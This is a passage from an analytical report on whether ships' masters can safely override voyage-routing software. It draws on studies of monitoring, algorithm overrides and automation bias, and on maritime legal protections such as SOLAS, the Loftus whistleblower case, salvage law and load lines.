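None of these studies measured the effect of voyage optimisation software. The Cardiff interviews took place before the current tools existed, and the open-ended question in the later survey was about the Code. The closest recent evidence comes from Rehmatulla and colleagues, who found that captains had "answerable autonomy" over routing. That sounds milder than paralysis, but they were studying fuel saving, where a wrong decision costs money and seldom endangers anyone.

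The Cardiff researchers examined the monitoring that optimisation software depends on. According to Linington, most ships around 2000 faxed a daily report to their managers. By 2019 a ship could transmit its course, speed and engine performance continuously, and managers had begun to second-guess decisions that officers used to make alone. New rules, checklists and record-keeping duties arrived over the same decades, so the interviews cannot separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of paperwork or insecure jobs.

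How soon a manager sees the data probably matters in itself. When news of a detour came in the next day's fax, the manager could complain about the cost, but the ship might already be clear of the storm. Live tracking lets the manager telephone while the master still has time to turn back towards the storm.

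## Experiments and field data on people who may override software

In 2014 Virgin Atlantic tested how monitoring affects its captains, whose position is much like that of a ship's master. They command the aircraft, answer for its safety and had "absolute authority" over decisions about fuel. *A new approach to an age-old problem* (Gosnell, List and Metcalfe, 2017) reports the experiment, which did not change that authority or the captains' contracts. The researchers studied all 335 eligible captains for eight months and collected data on 42,012 flights from before, during and after the experiment.

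### Fuel targets for airline captains

The researchers scored three decisions. Just before departure, a captain works out with pen and paper how much fuel the aircraft's final weight requires, and the researchers counted a load as correct if it was within 200 kilograms of that amount. They counted a flight as efficient if it burned no more fuel than its updated plan allowed. The third decision was whether to shut down an engine on the way to the gate after landing.

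All the captains knew that researchers and the airline's fuel staff were measuring them. They were randomly assigned to four groups, one of which received nothing more. The second group got a monthly letter at home with their own scores. The third got the letters and a personal target for each decision. J-PAL's *Managerial Practices for Improved Productivity of Skilled Workers in the UK*, a summary from a research network, puts these targets at 25 percentage points above each captain's earlier score. The fourth group got the letters and targets, plus a £10 donation to charity for every target they met.

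| What captains received | Captains | Correct fuel load | Efficient flight | Engine shut down after landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of monitoring only (change from the 13 months before, in percentage points) | 85 | +2.2 | +16.5 | +15.5 |
| Monthly scores (extra change) | 85 | +0.7 | +1.7 | +8.1 |
| Scores and targets (extra change) | 81 | +2.1 | +3.7 | +9.7 |
| Scores, targets and donations (extra change) | 84 | +2.5 | +4.7 | +8.9 |

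Monitoring seems to have changed the captains' behaviour more than any letter did. Captains who received only the notice flew efficiently on 31.1% of flights before the experiment and 47.6% during it. Every captain received the notice, so this only compares behaviour over time, and something else at the airline may have contributed to the increase. The targets also changed decisions that legally remained the captain's own. Their effect was smaller, but the evidence for it is stronger because the researchers assigned the targets at random.

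In the six months after the letters stopped, captains who had received only notice improved further, to 54.8%. Gosnell and colleagues see this as a sign that the captains had learnt what the company valued, because just a reaction to being watched should have faded. A ship's master who learns that the office counts tonnes of fuel could change in the same way without being told to.

The study provides little evidence about safety. The UK aviation regulator and the pilots' unions approved the plans beforehand, and J-PAL reports that flight delays did not increase, but the researchers did not test a safety outcome. Accidents are far too rare to show up in 42,012 flights, so a test would have had to measure warning signs such as landings with little fuel in reserve.

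The fuel-load score comes closest to measuring a safety margin, because a captain who adds extra fuel as a precaution can fail it. This score changed least, and J-PAL does not consider the differences between the groups statistically significant. Captains may have been protecting their margin, or may have found the fuel calculation more trouble than switching off an engine.

Virgin Atlantic also removed most of the threat from its targets. It promised captains that their data would stay anonymous, would not affect their pay or careers and would not be used in a league table. The targets left room for exceptions. A captain who had flown efficiently on 34% of flights would have had a target of 59%. Captains averaged five flights a month, so three efficient flights were enough to meet that target, which left two for bad weather or anything else. The captains also had strong unions, while many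 ships' masters work on short contracts, so the same monitoring could put more pressure on a master.

The researchers later helped a start-up, Signol, which sells a similar service to airlines and shipping companies. Virgin Atlantic now gives all its captains personal fuel goals, while flight operations managers see only anonymised summaries, according to Aircraft IT (2025). Clean Shipping International's *Crew Behaviour Change Trial Helps Sustainability Effort* (2024) reports that crews on four tankers made fuel-saving decisions 21% more often during a six-month trial. The ships' manager, Bernhard Schulte Shipmanagement, stresses in *every seafarer can have an impact on greener shipping* that participation was voluntary and that seafarers must be able to trust the method to respect their autonomy and privacy. These are commercial accounts of fuel saving, not safety studies. Still, anonymised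 summaries are a real alternative to routing platforms that show the office how often each master accepts a route.

### Overrides that made money and overrides that lost it

If most overrides were mistakes, a company would be right to discourage them. Retailers can test directly whether they are mistakes by applying an employee's override in some shops and ignoring it in others.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at an American car-parts chain. Software flagged slow-selling products for removal from the shelves, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of its choices. For 12 months the chain followed the buyers in some stores and the software in a random selection of others, across more than 30,000 products. The stores that followed the buyers made 5.77% less profit.

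The buyers did much better with parts new to the market, where their overrides raised profit by more than 23%. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) explains that a new part has no sales record for software to learn from, whereas buyers can ask manufacturers what car dealers are ordering. But most of the parts were older, and the buyers lost more on those than they gained on the new ones.

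A later experiment at a spare parts chain gave the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants adjust the demand forecast before an algorithm used it to set stock levels. Profit was 4.92% higher than with automation alone. According to the appendix, the top-earning fifth of products accounted for 97% of the net gain, while adjustments to some low-earning products lost money. Among established products, the 24 merchants adjusted about four in five in both the higher-earning and the lower-earning half, so they had not concentrated on the products where adjustments added most to profit.

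The appendix also shows why good information does not guarantee a good override. If ε is the software's error and η is the person's adjustment, the variance of the error that remains is

Var(ε + η) = Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2 Cov(ε, η)

Every adjustment adds some noise, Var(η). Adjustments improve the result only if they offset the software's errors by enough to outweigh that noise, which requires Cov(ε, η) to be below −½ Var(η). In the experiment, the merchants' adjustments added 2,361 units of variance, but their covariance with the software's errors was −2,065, so the total variance fell by nearly 1,770. By the same reasoning, a master who knows something the software does not may still make routes worse on average if he also changes them for reasons unrelated to that knowledge.

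At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, the algorithm's price takes effect unless a manager lowers it, much as a recommended route stands unless a ship's master rejects it. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments there. In one, with 32,000 products, the researchers blocked overrides that a company formula predicted would do badly, and profit rose. In the other, with 650,000 products, they blocked overrides regardless of the prediction. Revenue fell and profit did not change significantly, because good overrides were blocked along with bad ones. Zalando's managers understood fashion trends that the algorithm could not detect, but they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could adapt to each market.

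Zalando's formula screened overrides by comparing the profit margins that the two prices would probably earn. If a shipping company screened masters' overrides in the same way, it would compare the predicted costs of two voyages and so reject a detour around any danger that the software had left out. Blocking a detour that the master judged necessary for safety would also breach SOLAS regulation V/34-1.

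The direction of an override may also matter. *Forecast value added in demand planning*, by Goodwin and De Baets, pooled about 147,000 sales forecasts from six studies and found that human adjustments helped for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to do harm, while downward ones usually helped, especially when they were large. This fits the case for protecting a master's cautious decisions more than his risky ones, although forecasting sales is very different from commanding a ship in a storm.

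These retail studies are the best evidence that overrides are not always good, and nothing suggests that masters avoid the same mistakes. But a shop's profit shows within months whether the buyer was right, while the benefit of a detour around a storm can almost never be seen.

In the earlier example, a detour costs $24,400 and avoids a 0.1% chance of a $50 million loss. A hundred such detours cost $2.44 million and avoid an expected loss of $5 million. Yet if 100 other ships took the direct route, there would be a 90% chance that none had an accident, and a retail-style trial would then record every detour as waste.

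### Following wrong advice and rejecting good advice

Unlike the car parts buyers, who trusted software too little, people with automation bias trust it too much. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the standard definition, which covers two kinds of error. A master makes a commission error if he follows a recommended route into a storm, and an omission error if he overlooks a shoal because the system gave no warning.

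Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied a ship's collision-avoidance aid using psychology students instead of sailors. The aid recommended a left or right turn and was wrong in 4 of the 32 encounters that required a turn. The students had eight seconds to respond.

In an earlier study, students followed a similar aid only 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. Even if they had caught all its errors, more than half of the advice they rejected would have been good. They were especially reluctant to turn left when the aid advised it, because they had learnt a rule to turn right and pass behind the other ship. Those who rejected the aid's advice passed much closer to the other ship.

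For the 2025 experiments, Pharmer and colleagues built the collision rules into the aid and told students in advance what it took into account. Compliance rose and the students steered more safely. The explanation may have helped, but so may the change to the aid, which made its advice agree more often with the rules. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence beside each recommendation brought no benefit. Students also followed the aid less on harder problems, where it made more mistakes, so they were not simply relying on it when they got stuck.

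The students were working for course credit, and a wrong turn had no consequences for them. Experienced officers took part in a survey by Jirak and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*. It drew 66 complete responses, about half from captains or watch officers. Respondents judged pictures of ships on converging courses and then saw an AI assistant's recommendation. Their trust in the assistant was moderate, and most said it had not changed what they meant to do. But the assistant was always right and the respondents generally were too, so the survey cannot show whether they would have caught a mistake by the assistant. Some worried that junior officers would stop judging traffic for themselves.

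Studies of non-experts may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine recruited online workers, who had good reason to finish quickly and no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did a task from their own job, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. A ship's master has much more reason to check a route into a hurricane than one of many small course changes in a day.

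Time pressure has no consistent effect on how much people rely on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, cites one experiment in which hurried people relied on it more and another in which they relied on it less. The researchers suggest that the effect depends on the task. They also cite evidence that less experienced doctors were more likely to change a diagnosis when a system's output contradicted it, which supports the officers' worry about their juniors.

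Accountability can help, depending on what people must answer for. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, people using an automated aid in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-bias errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. A company would come closer to those conditions if it asked masters to explain the routes they accept as well as the ones they reject, instead of questioning only the rejections.

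### naviHealth and a target for agreeing with the software

In American health insurance, managers reportedly held staff accountable for how closely they matched a program's predictions. The program, nH Predict, estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital, for example in a rehabilitation centre. It comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news outlet STAT found internal documents in which managers told clinical staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the projected number of days.

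A margin of 1% leaves almost no room for judgement. For a predicted stay of 20 days, it is less than five hours, and one extra day exceeds it for any predicted stay under 100 days. If managers applied the target to an average across patients, an employee could support a longer stay for one patient only by shortening other patients' stays.

UnitedHealth disputes that the program determines what the company pays for. Its subsidiary Optum told Becker's, a trade publication, that the program is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow government criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Staff may therefore have been formally free to depart from the prediction, but that would not refute STAT's report about the target.

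The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used the program to deny care wrongfully. A federal court in Minnesota dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. In March 2026 a magistrate judge largely sided with the families and ordered UnitedHealth to produce a wide range of documents, Becker's reported. By August the parties were disputing whether the company could still add a defence to the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance, according to *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). The case had not yet established what part the program played in coverage decisions.

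Virgin Atlantic set captains a target for saving fuel and let them choose how to meet it, whereas the target that STAT reported at naviHealth would have penalised employees for disagreeing with the program, even when they were right.

A shipping company could easily do the same, since suppliers already publish the share of recommendations that masters follow. If it told masters to accept 95% of routes and sent each one 20 recommendations a month, a master could reject only one a month. A master who rejected a route in the first week to avoid an uncomfortable swell would miss the target if he rejected another in the third week to avoid a storm.

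The comparison is limited because an insurance employee has no command and does not share the patient's danger, while a master who accepts a bad route is on board the ship. The master therefore has a stronger reason to ignore such a target, though perhaps not when the loss of safety margin is small.

### What makes a justified override more likely

People made good overrides when they had information that the software lacked. The car parts buyers had such information about new products, and a master often has it about the condition of his ship. The two car parts experiments suggest that it may be better to let people correct the software's inputs than to have them reject its output. The experiments involved different decisions, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it would be easy to act on. A master could enter a lower wave limit or a maximum engine speed, and the software could then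 find the best route within that limit.

Expertise and a personal stake in the result seem to protect people from following bad advice, though they did not stop the buyers from rejecting good advice. Explaining in advance what the software considers may reduce both errors, because users who know what it leaves out can concentrate on that. A target for how often users agree with the software would probably discourage good and bad overrides alike. None of these studies tested that directly, and none measured how fear of losing a job affects overrides.

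An experiment with working masters could test both by extending the simulator test suggested earlier, in which masters review recommended routes that include a faulty one. Half the masters, chosen at random, would know that their own company would see each rejection, along with the master's name and the cost of rejecting the route. The rest would know that only a panel of outside masters would see their decisions. The researchers would also count rejections of sound routes, because a master who rejected every route would catch every fault.

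Such a study could be fairly small. If half the masters rejected the faulty route when their company was watching and 70% did so when it was not, about 93 masters in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Virgin Atlantic's groups were slightly smaller, with between 81 and 85 captains each. The study could also use the same masters to test the display, by showing half of each group one route marked as the best and the other half two unmarked routes with their costs and risks.

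A company with a large fleet could follow up at sea, where masters' jobs are at stake. It would remove masters' names from the override reports sent to the office by a randomly chosen half of its ships. Researchers would then compare how close the two halves of the fleet sailed to their weather limits in similar conditions. If the ships with named reports sailed closer, the company would know that named reports were reducing the safety margin, without waiting for an accident.

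## Protections that made refusal possible at sea

Leaving masters' names out of override reports would be a new kind of protection, but shipping has had others for more than a century. Some punish people who interfere with the master or compensate a master who loses his job. Others settle in advance who pays for a refusal, or set a limit so that nobody has to refuse. They differ in what they would change for a master who wants to take the 200-mile detour, and in how much evidence shows they work.

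### Criminal penalties for interference

*The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* barred the owner, charterer, manager "or any other person" from preventing or restricting a decision that the master considered necessary for safe navigation. Doing so without a reasonable excuse was a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The regulations covered British ships everywhere and foreign ships in British waters. They put into UK law a SOLAS regulation from 1995, the predecessor of today's regulation V/34-1.

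The rule is now in *The Merchant Shipping (Safety of Navigation) Regulations 2020*, with the same maximum sentence. The regulations make interference an offence "by the person responsible" but do not say who that is. The UK Government plans to replace them in 2027, and its *Annex D Offences and Penalties Comparison Table between 2020 and 2026 Regs* shows a new version that names the owner, the charterer and the company. This would probably make little difference in court, since a charterer who interfered could already be the person responsible. It could matter more to charterers' staff who send routing instructions and may never have thought they could be prosecuted.

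A prosecutor's most important witness would be the master, who might still work for the accused. If he had yielded to pressure, he would have to testify that he had thought a detour necessary but had not taken it. The prosecutor would also have to prove that somebody restricted him, which is difficult when the only evidence is a message giving the cost of the detour as $24,400. The guidance that would accompany the new regulations, *Draft MGN 610 (M+F) Amendment 2 Navigation* (2026), quotes the rule and defines "company" but gives no examples of interference.

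British law also does not cover most of the world's shipping. For example, a charterer in Singapore who presses the master of a Liberian ship off Japan commits no offence under it.

The number of prosecutions would be a poor measure of the ban's effect, because a low number could mean either that the threat works or that nobody enforces the ban. The ban may be most useful when a master quotes it in an email and mentions the prison sentence, because this gives an operations manager a reason to call a lawyer before pressing him further.

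### Protection from dismissal

In November 1979 IMO's member governments adopted a resolution, *Decisions of the Shipmaster with Regard to Maritime Safety and Marine Environment Protection*, that invited each of them to ensure that no owner or charterer constrained the master's professional judgement on safety. It also invited them to protect masters from "unjustifiable dismissal or other unjustifiable action" for using that judgement properly. This protection was to include a right of appeal and could come from legislation, collective agreements or employment contracts.

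In 1979, IMO Resolution A.443(XI) invited governments to ensure that shipowners and charterers do not constrain a master's safety decisions, and that masters are protected from "unjustifiable dismissal or other unjustifiable action" for making them. SOLAS later made the first protection binding. The second was left to governments, so it depends on the law that governs the master's employment and on whether the master has a strong union. The phrase "other unjustifiable action" is broad enough to cover a company that does not offer the next contract, but a master would find that hard to prove.

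In the United States, the Seaman's Protection Act protects seamen, including masters, who in good faith report a safety violation to the Coast Guard or are about to do so. It also protects seamen who refuse a duty because they reasonably expect it to cause serious injury, but only if they have first asked the employer to correct the danger.

Under the rules for these cases from the federal workplace safety agency (OSHA, 2016), a complaint goes first to the agency's investigators, then to a judge who hears the evidence afresh, then to a review board and finally to the courts. The seaman must prove that he made a protected report, that the employer knew about it, that the employer acted against him and that the report contributed to that decision. The employer can then escape liability only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

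Captain John Loftus tested the Act in a case against his employer, Horizon Lines. According to the judge's ruling in *John R. Loftus v. Horizon Lines, Inc* (US Department of Labor, 2016), Loftus commanded the container ship *Horizon Trader* between New Jersey, Florida and Puerto Rico. In October 2011 he reported repeated fires in the ship's power boxes to the Coast Guard and to the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), which inspects ships for the Coast Guard. Coast Guard inspectors then condemned a substantial amount of equipment. Loftus made or threatened further reports in August 2012 and February 2013, while Horizon was on probation for pollution offences.

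On 6 March 2013 a swinging door severely injured the chief mate. By that night the ship was rolling to 50 degrees in winds of 100 knots. A superintendent ashore demanded drug tests on three other crew members at least nine times, by the judge's count. Loftus answered that he was not leaving the bridge, and added, in capitals, "SAFETY OF THE SHIP FIRST." The ship reached port without damage to the hull or the containers on deck.

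Loftus's refusal had worked at sea. In April he complained to the Coast Guard that Horizon had lost sight of the ship's overall safety, and to ABS that the company's demands had put the ship at risk. On 28 May Horizon removed him from command and offered him a job as chief mate, which he declined. In its letter, Horizon blamed him for sending the injured man on deck in heavy weather. The judge found that the wind had been only about 20 knots, that Horizon had decided to punish Loftus before finishing its investigation, and that the accident was a pretext.

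An arbitration ended in Horizon's favour and OSHA dismissed Loftus's complaint before he won $655,198.90 in back pay, $10,000 for emotional distress and $225,000 in punitive damages, plus interest and costs. The review board upheld the award on 24 May 2018, almost five years after his removal, and gCaptain (2018) reported the judgment as $1.1 million. He could not return to his command by the time of the hearing because Horizon had ceased operations in January 2015.

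Even partial compensation can change a master's decision. In the earlier example, because of the risk to his job, the detour was worthwhile for the master only if the chance of an accident exceeded 0.16%. If the law reliably replaced half of his loss, that threshold would fall to 0.08%. If it replaced about 70%, the detour would be worthwhile for him in the same conditions as for everyone else combined. A master who expects to wait five years and lose twice before winning compensation would count on far less than 70%.

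Few seamen bring cases under the Act. The US Department of Labor lists 31 cases that reached its judges between the 2012 and 2025 financial years, or about two a year. Ten ended in settlement, and judges made awards in three. Goetsch (2023), in *A Landmark Seaman's Protection Act Development*, blames the shortage of cases on shipping companies that forbid crews to report safety concerns directly to the Coast Guard. He was Loftus's lawyer, so he has an interest in more such cases, but expert witnesses at the hearing also said such bans were standard practice in the industry.

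The ruling was based on Loftus's reports to the authorities, not on his refusal to leave the bridge, and that difference can decide a case. The ruling describes a skipper who lost in 1990 under an earlier version of the Act. He had telephoned the Coast Guard to ask whether a 12-hour limit on daily work still applied, then told his supervisor that he would refuse to exceed it. The company laid him off. A federal appeals court held that he had only made an inquiry, because he had neither named his employer nor filed a complaint. The Act now covers some refusals, but a question like his may still not count as a report.

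### The power to sign a salvage contract

Salvage law lets the master agree to a rescue in an emergency before anyone ashore has approved the cost. Salvage is the rescue of a ship or its cargo from danger at sea, usually for a reward. Under Lloyd's Open Form, a standard contract, the rescuer is paid only if the rescue succeeds, and an arbitrator sets the amount afterwards. The master and the rescuer can therefore sign at once without discussing a price.

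The tanker *Amoco Cadiz* is the best-known case of a master who did not sign Lloyd's Open Form at once. Its steering failed north of the French island of Ushant on 16 March 1978, and the German tug *Pacific* offered help under that contract. The master declined, hoping for an ordinary towing contract, which normally costs less. He accepted after about four hours of towing attempts, according to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Amoco Transport Co. v. Bugsier Reederei & Bergungs A.G*. The tow line broke, and the tanker ran aground and broke apart. It spilled most of its 220,000 tons of crude oil and polluted about 180 miles of coast, according to the US Court of Appeals, Seventh Circuit's *In the Matter of Oil Spill by the Amoco Cadiz* (1992).

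The tug's crew had started connecting the tow line while the two captains were still arguing. People often blame the wreck on haggling, but a summary from the reference publisher EBSCO concludes that the disagreement does not appear to have affected the outcome. The case is therefore weak evidence that a quicker signature would have saved the ship, and better evidence that a master with a drifting tanker may still feel he has to bargain over his owner's money.

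The International Convention on Salvage of 1989 gives the master authority to sign a salvage contract on behalf of the shipowner and the owners of the cargo. A court may later change the terms if they are unfair and the parties agreed to them under the influence of danger. The master can therefore accept help immediately and let others argue about the price. This authority is narrower than his general authority over safety under section 5.2 of the ISM Code, but it lets him commit other people's money to salvage.

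Masters now use this power less than they once did. Shaw (2022), in *Independent Review into the Potential for Delays in the Contracting and Engagement*, found that others have often taken the decision away from masters, despite their knowledge of the ship and their authority under the ISM Code. Masters once signed contracts without consulting anyone, but they can now reach the office at any hour, which gives owners and insurers time to look for a cheaper contract. Shaw accepts that this contact can improve the decision when the danger is not immediate, but concludes that financial considerations contribute to delay and that delays appear to be increasing.

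Shaw had dealt with more than 700 incidents as a British government official, including the *Hoegh Osaka*. His review is based on about 120 completed questionnaires out of more than 300 sent, and he was disappointed by the response from shipowners and some insurers. More than 80% of respondents thought that avoidable delays might let an emergency get worse. This is informed opinion about what could happen, not a count of ships lost to delay. Liability insurers commissioned the review, but he accepted the work on the condition that he had complete independence.

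The master kept his power to sign, but better communications moved the decision to the office ashore. Routing platforms could move decisions about weather there too. Once a manager can see within seconds what a detour would cost, a master who does not consult the office first may look reckless, even though no rule requires him to ask.

Shaw reports that some maritime authorities can choose a salvor and a contract themselves, at the owner's expense, if the owner delays unreasonably while lives or the environment are in danger. This gives owners a reason to decide quickly, because they lose control of the price if they do not.

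An equivalent for routing would be an allowance that a master may spend on safety detours without asking anyone. This is an inference from salvage law; Shaw does not propose it. An allowance of $25,000 per voyage would cover the $24,400 detour at 12 knots. Keeping the original arrival time would raise the cost to $33,000, so the company would also have to let the master change the arrival time. Managers might come to treat $25,000 as the most a detour should cost. To prevent this, the charter or the SMS would have to state that the master can exceed the allowance when safety requires it.

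### Charter terms that pay for a refusal

Ordinary charters leave the parties to argue about who pays for a detour, but war-risk clauses settle much of this before the voyage. BIMCO's standard clause for time charters lets the master or the owners refuse to send the ship into an area if they reasonably judge that it may face war risks there. The clause treats this refusal as performance of the charter, not as a deviation, so the charterer loses the usual argument that the longer route broke the contract. If the ship enters a dangerous area, the charterer reimburses the owner for additional insurance premiums.

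The clause still requires a reasonable judgement, and English courts have asked for a real likelihood of danger rather than a bare possibility. The main difference from a storm detour is that the parties agreed beforehand that avoiding this kind of danger is part of the service the charterer bought.

Agreements between maritime unions and employers give seafarers a separate protection. The agreements list certain waters as warlike areas, where crew members may refuse to sail. The company then pays for their journey home and two months' basic wages as compensation. A seafarer does not have to prove that his fear is reasonable, because a joint committee has already assessed the danger. The protection does not cover crews without such an agreement, or areas that the committee has not yet listed.

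General average is a much older way to share costs. If a master deliberately sacrifices part of the cargo or incurs an extraordinary expense to save the ship and everything on board, all the owners of the saved property contribute in proportion to its value. For example, if a master reasonably spends $1 million to save a ship worth $30 million and cargo worth $20 million, the shipowner bears $600,000 and the cargo owners $400,000. The master can therefore throw the nearest containers overboard without ruining their owners or having to consider whose they are.

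The sharing works only partly when somebody was at fault. The owners of the *CMA CGM Libra* could not collect about $800,000 from some cargo owners because a defective passage plan had made the ship unseaworthy. A master whose mistake caused the danger therefore still costs his employer money, even if he handles the emergency well.

An ordinary weather detour does not qualify for general average, because avoiding storms is a normal part of a voyage and the rules exclude losses from delay. If the rules did apply, the shipowner in this example would bear $14,640 of the detour's $24,400 cost and the cargo owners would bear $9,760. Splitting $9,760 among the owners of thousands of containers and collecting each share would probably cost more than it was worth.

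The war-risk clause is the better model for routing. A charter could provide that, whenever an agreed forecaster's warning covers the recommended route, hire continues and the longer route counts as due performance. The master would still decide where to go, but the forecaster would settle most disputes about whether the danger was real. This proposal is also an inference, and it would not help a master who refuses a route because of a weakness in the ship that no forecaster can see.

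The effect of these arrangements on payments is easier to show than their effect on masters' decisions. A better test of the effect on decisions would compare how far ships divert around the same storm with and without a charter that promises continued hire.

### The load line and other fixed limits

When the line painted on the hull is already at the waterline, a ship's master can refuse more cargo without needing courage. In the 1870s the British member of Parliament Samuel Plimsoll campaigned against owners who sent overloaded ships to sea. An act of 1876 required ships to carry a mark showing how deeply they could be loaded, but the owner decided where to put it and, having the strongest interest in loading more cargo, could choose a higher line. The law did not fix the mark's position until the 1890s.

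Today the flag State, or a classification society acting for it, assigns each ship's load line marks under an international convention. The permitted depth depends on the sea area and the season, and a ship must float higher in a winter zone than in a tropical one. Officials therefore judged the weather in general terms long before the ship reached the berth. Anyone on the quay can see whether the ship complies, and neither the master nor the charterer can bargain over the limit.

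The number of lives the load line saved is hard to measure, because ships were also changing from wood and sail to steel and steam. But the line has an advantage in protecting masters over every rule that depends on their judgement. An officer who stops loading at the line does not have to justify his caution, and the charterer cannot find a bolder master who could lawfully load more.

Similarly, SOLAS regulation V/30 requires a passenger ship on an international voyage to carry a list of its operational limitations. According to the UK's draft guidance, these can include restrictions on speed, weather, sea state and geographical area. The 2020 regulations make both the owner and the master liable for a breach, with up to two years in prison, so a master who keeps to the list also protects the owner from prosecution for breaching it.

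Cargo ships that use routing software could have the same kind of limit. The flag State or a classification society would approve maximum wave heights for different loading conditions, and the charterer could not raise them on the platform. A master could still choose a lower limit on the day. This suggestion is inferred from the load line and regulation V/30. It would address the problem of 1876, which recurs when a charterer both pays for the software and sets its weather thresholds.

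A fixed limit can also become a target. Owners load ships down to the mark when they have enough cargo, and an optimiser with a six-metre limit may likewise send a ship through waves of 5.8 metres. Whoever sets the limit has to leave a margin for forecast errors and for ships in poor condition. The charter should also state that a route inside the limit is not necessarily safe, or the charterer will have a new argument against a cautious master.

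### The designated person and outside authorities

A master under pressure may need someone outside the chain of people applying it. IMO (1989) asked governments to ensure they could identify and contact the person an owner had entrusted with a ship's safety. The ISM Code later added the designated person ashore.

However, the designated person works for the company, and *El Faro*'s had too many other duties to follow the storm. The designated person for the *Horizon Trader* was also the company's environmental compliance manager. After Loftus complained about the drug tests, the designated person and another manager came aboard to meet him. The designated person told Loftus to contact the company before going to regulators, so that it would look as though the company knew what it was doing. The judge called a policy of contacting the company first contrary to the purpose of the Act.

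At the same meeting, the designated person accepted that only the master could have decided whether to ignore the demands for tests. He supported the veto in principle but discouraged the report that might have prevented the next conflict. Shaw describes a different problem, which is that in a salvage emergency the designated person sometimes makes the decision on the master's behalf, although the role exists to support the ship. He recommends that anyone who does so make sure the master is satisfied with the plan.

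Crews can also complain outside the company. The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 lets seafarers report breaches of the rules on their working and living conditions to the flag State or port officials, and forbids reprisals against them. A master whose crew cannot get enough rest could use this procedure. It would be less useful to a master whose charterer wants him to sail through six-metre waves, because the convention does not cover the choice of route.

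Loftus's reports show when an outside authority can help. In 2011 he complained about equipment, and Coast Guard inspectors came aboard at two ports and condemned much of it. In April 2013 he asked about conflicting priorities during a storm. A Coast Guard inspector, himself a qualified master, accepted that Loftus's concerns were legitimate but said that the agency could intervene only if the company broke a regulation. Pressure from a routing platform would usually resemble the second complaint, because displaying a price breaks no rule and the storm, unlike a defective valve, is gone by the time an inspector can board in port.

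A partial remedy would be to alert someone outside the commercial department to a dangerous route when the charterer is sent the price of avoiding it. In *El Faro*'s case, a person ashore whose only task was to watch the storm could have questioned the master's plan that afternoon. This suggestion is also an inference, and the alert would help only if its recipient had the time and knowledge to respond.

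### The revision of the ISM guidelines

According to IMO's summary in *MSC 110th session*, its 2024 study recommended a complaint procedure in the ISM Code for reporting breaches. It also recommended strengthening the master's authority to "escalate" breaches to others outside the company, with protection for doing so. The study listed the master's authority among the elements of the Code that need strengthening, along with company structure, the duties of top management and the way companies manage change.

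In June 2025 IMO's Maritime Safety Committee agreed to revise, by 2028, the guidelines on how governments and companies apply the Code, but not the Code itself. ABS's *III 12* (2026) announces an "ISM Code overhaul" in its summary, but explains in the text that only the guidelines are changing. A sub-committee began the work at a meeting in July 2026 and set up a group to continue it by correspondence.

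ABS expects draft amendments at the next session, in summer 2027. DNV expects a report from the group at that session and the drafts one session later. The Maritime Safety Committee will also need to approve any result.

ABS expects the revision to address, among other subjects, formal complaint procedures and the master's authority to escalate non-compliance. The designated person may get direct access to top management "without qualification". A right to escalate would have contradicted the advice that Loftus should go to the company first. But a company could ignore a guideline more easily than a rule in the Code, and a master who relied on a guideline would still need national law to protect his job.

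Two other parts of the revision could affect routing software, although neither ABS nor DNV makes the connection. Companies might have to identify hazards before they make significant technological changes. Before installing a routing platform, a company would then have to ask who can alter its weather limits and who sees each override. Auditors could check the answers in port, which they can't do with a master's private decision to yield to pressure.

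The revision may also encourage companies to judge their safety systems by measured indicators instead of checklists. A company could usefully measure how close its ships sail to their weather limits. It could also choose the share of recommended routes that masters accept, because the platform already calculates it. Using that share as a safety indicator would reward obedience and make a justified refusal look like a safety failure.

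### Evidence and software equivalents

For each of these protections, the evidence does not show how many additional dangerous orders masters refused because of it. The table ranks the protections by strength of evidence, strongest first. The equivalents in the last column are inferences from how each protection works.

| Protection | Evidence | Main weakness | Possible equivalent for software-set plans |
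|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from dismissal | Judges have awarded money, and the Loftus ruling describes a reprisal in detail | Slow, and proven mainly for reports to authorities | Override logs that the company may not use in discipline or rehiring |
| Fixed limits | Outsiders can check compliance, but the effect on losses is hard to isolate | The limit becomes a target | Wave and wind limits that the charterer cannot raise |
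| Moving the cost | Long use in contracts, with no measured effect on masters' decisions | War-risk terms cover few dangers; general average excludes ordinary detours | Continued hire when an agreed forecaster has issued a warning |
| Powers granted in advance | Shaw's survey, which mainly documents how masters lost the decision | Easy contact with the office | A detour allowance that needs no permission |
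| Independent channel | Coast Guard action on equipment, but poor support from two designated persons | The employer pays the designated person | Storm alerts to someone outside the commercial department |
| Criminal ban | A clear rule whose deterrent effect is hard to observe | Pressure is difficult to prove | Guidance on when a priced message restricts the master |

A company choosing where to start should not simply follow this order. Protection from dismissal has the best evidence because it leaves court records, but it helps the master only after he has been punished. Limits that the charterer cannot alter and an agreement to continue hire would both protect him before he decides. They would also be easy to try, since the limits require a change to software permissions and the agreement requires a few lines in the charter.

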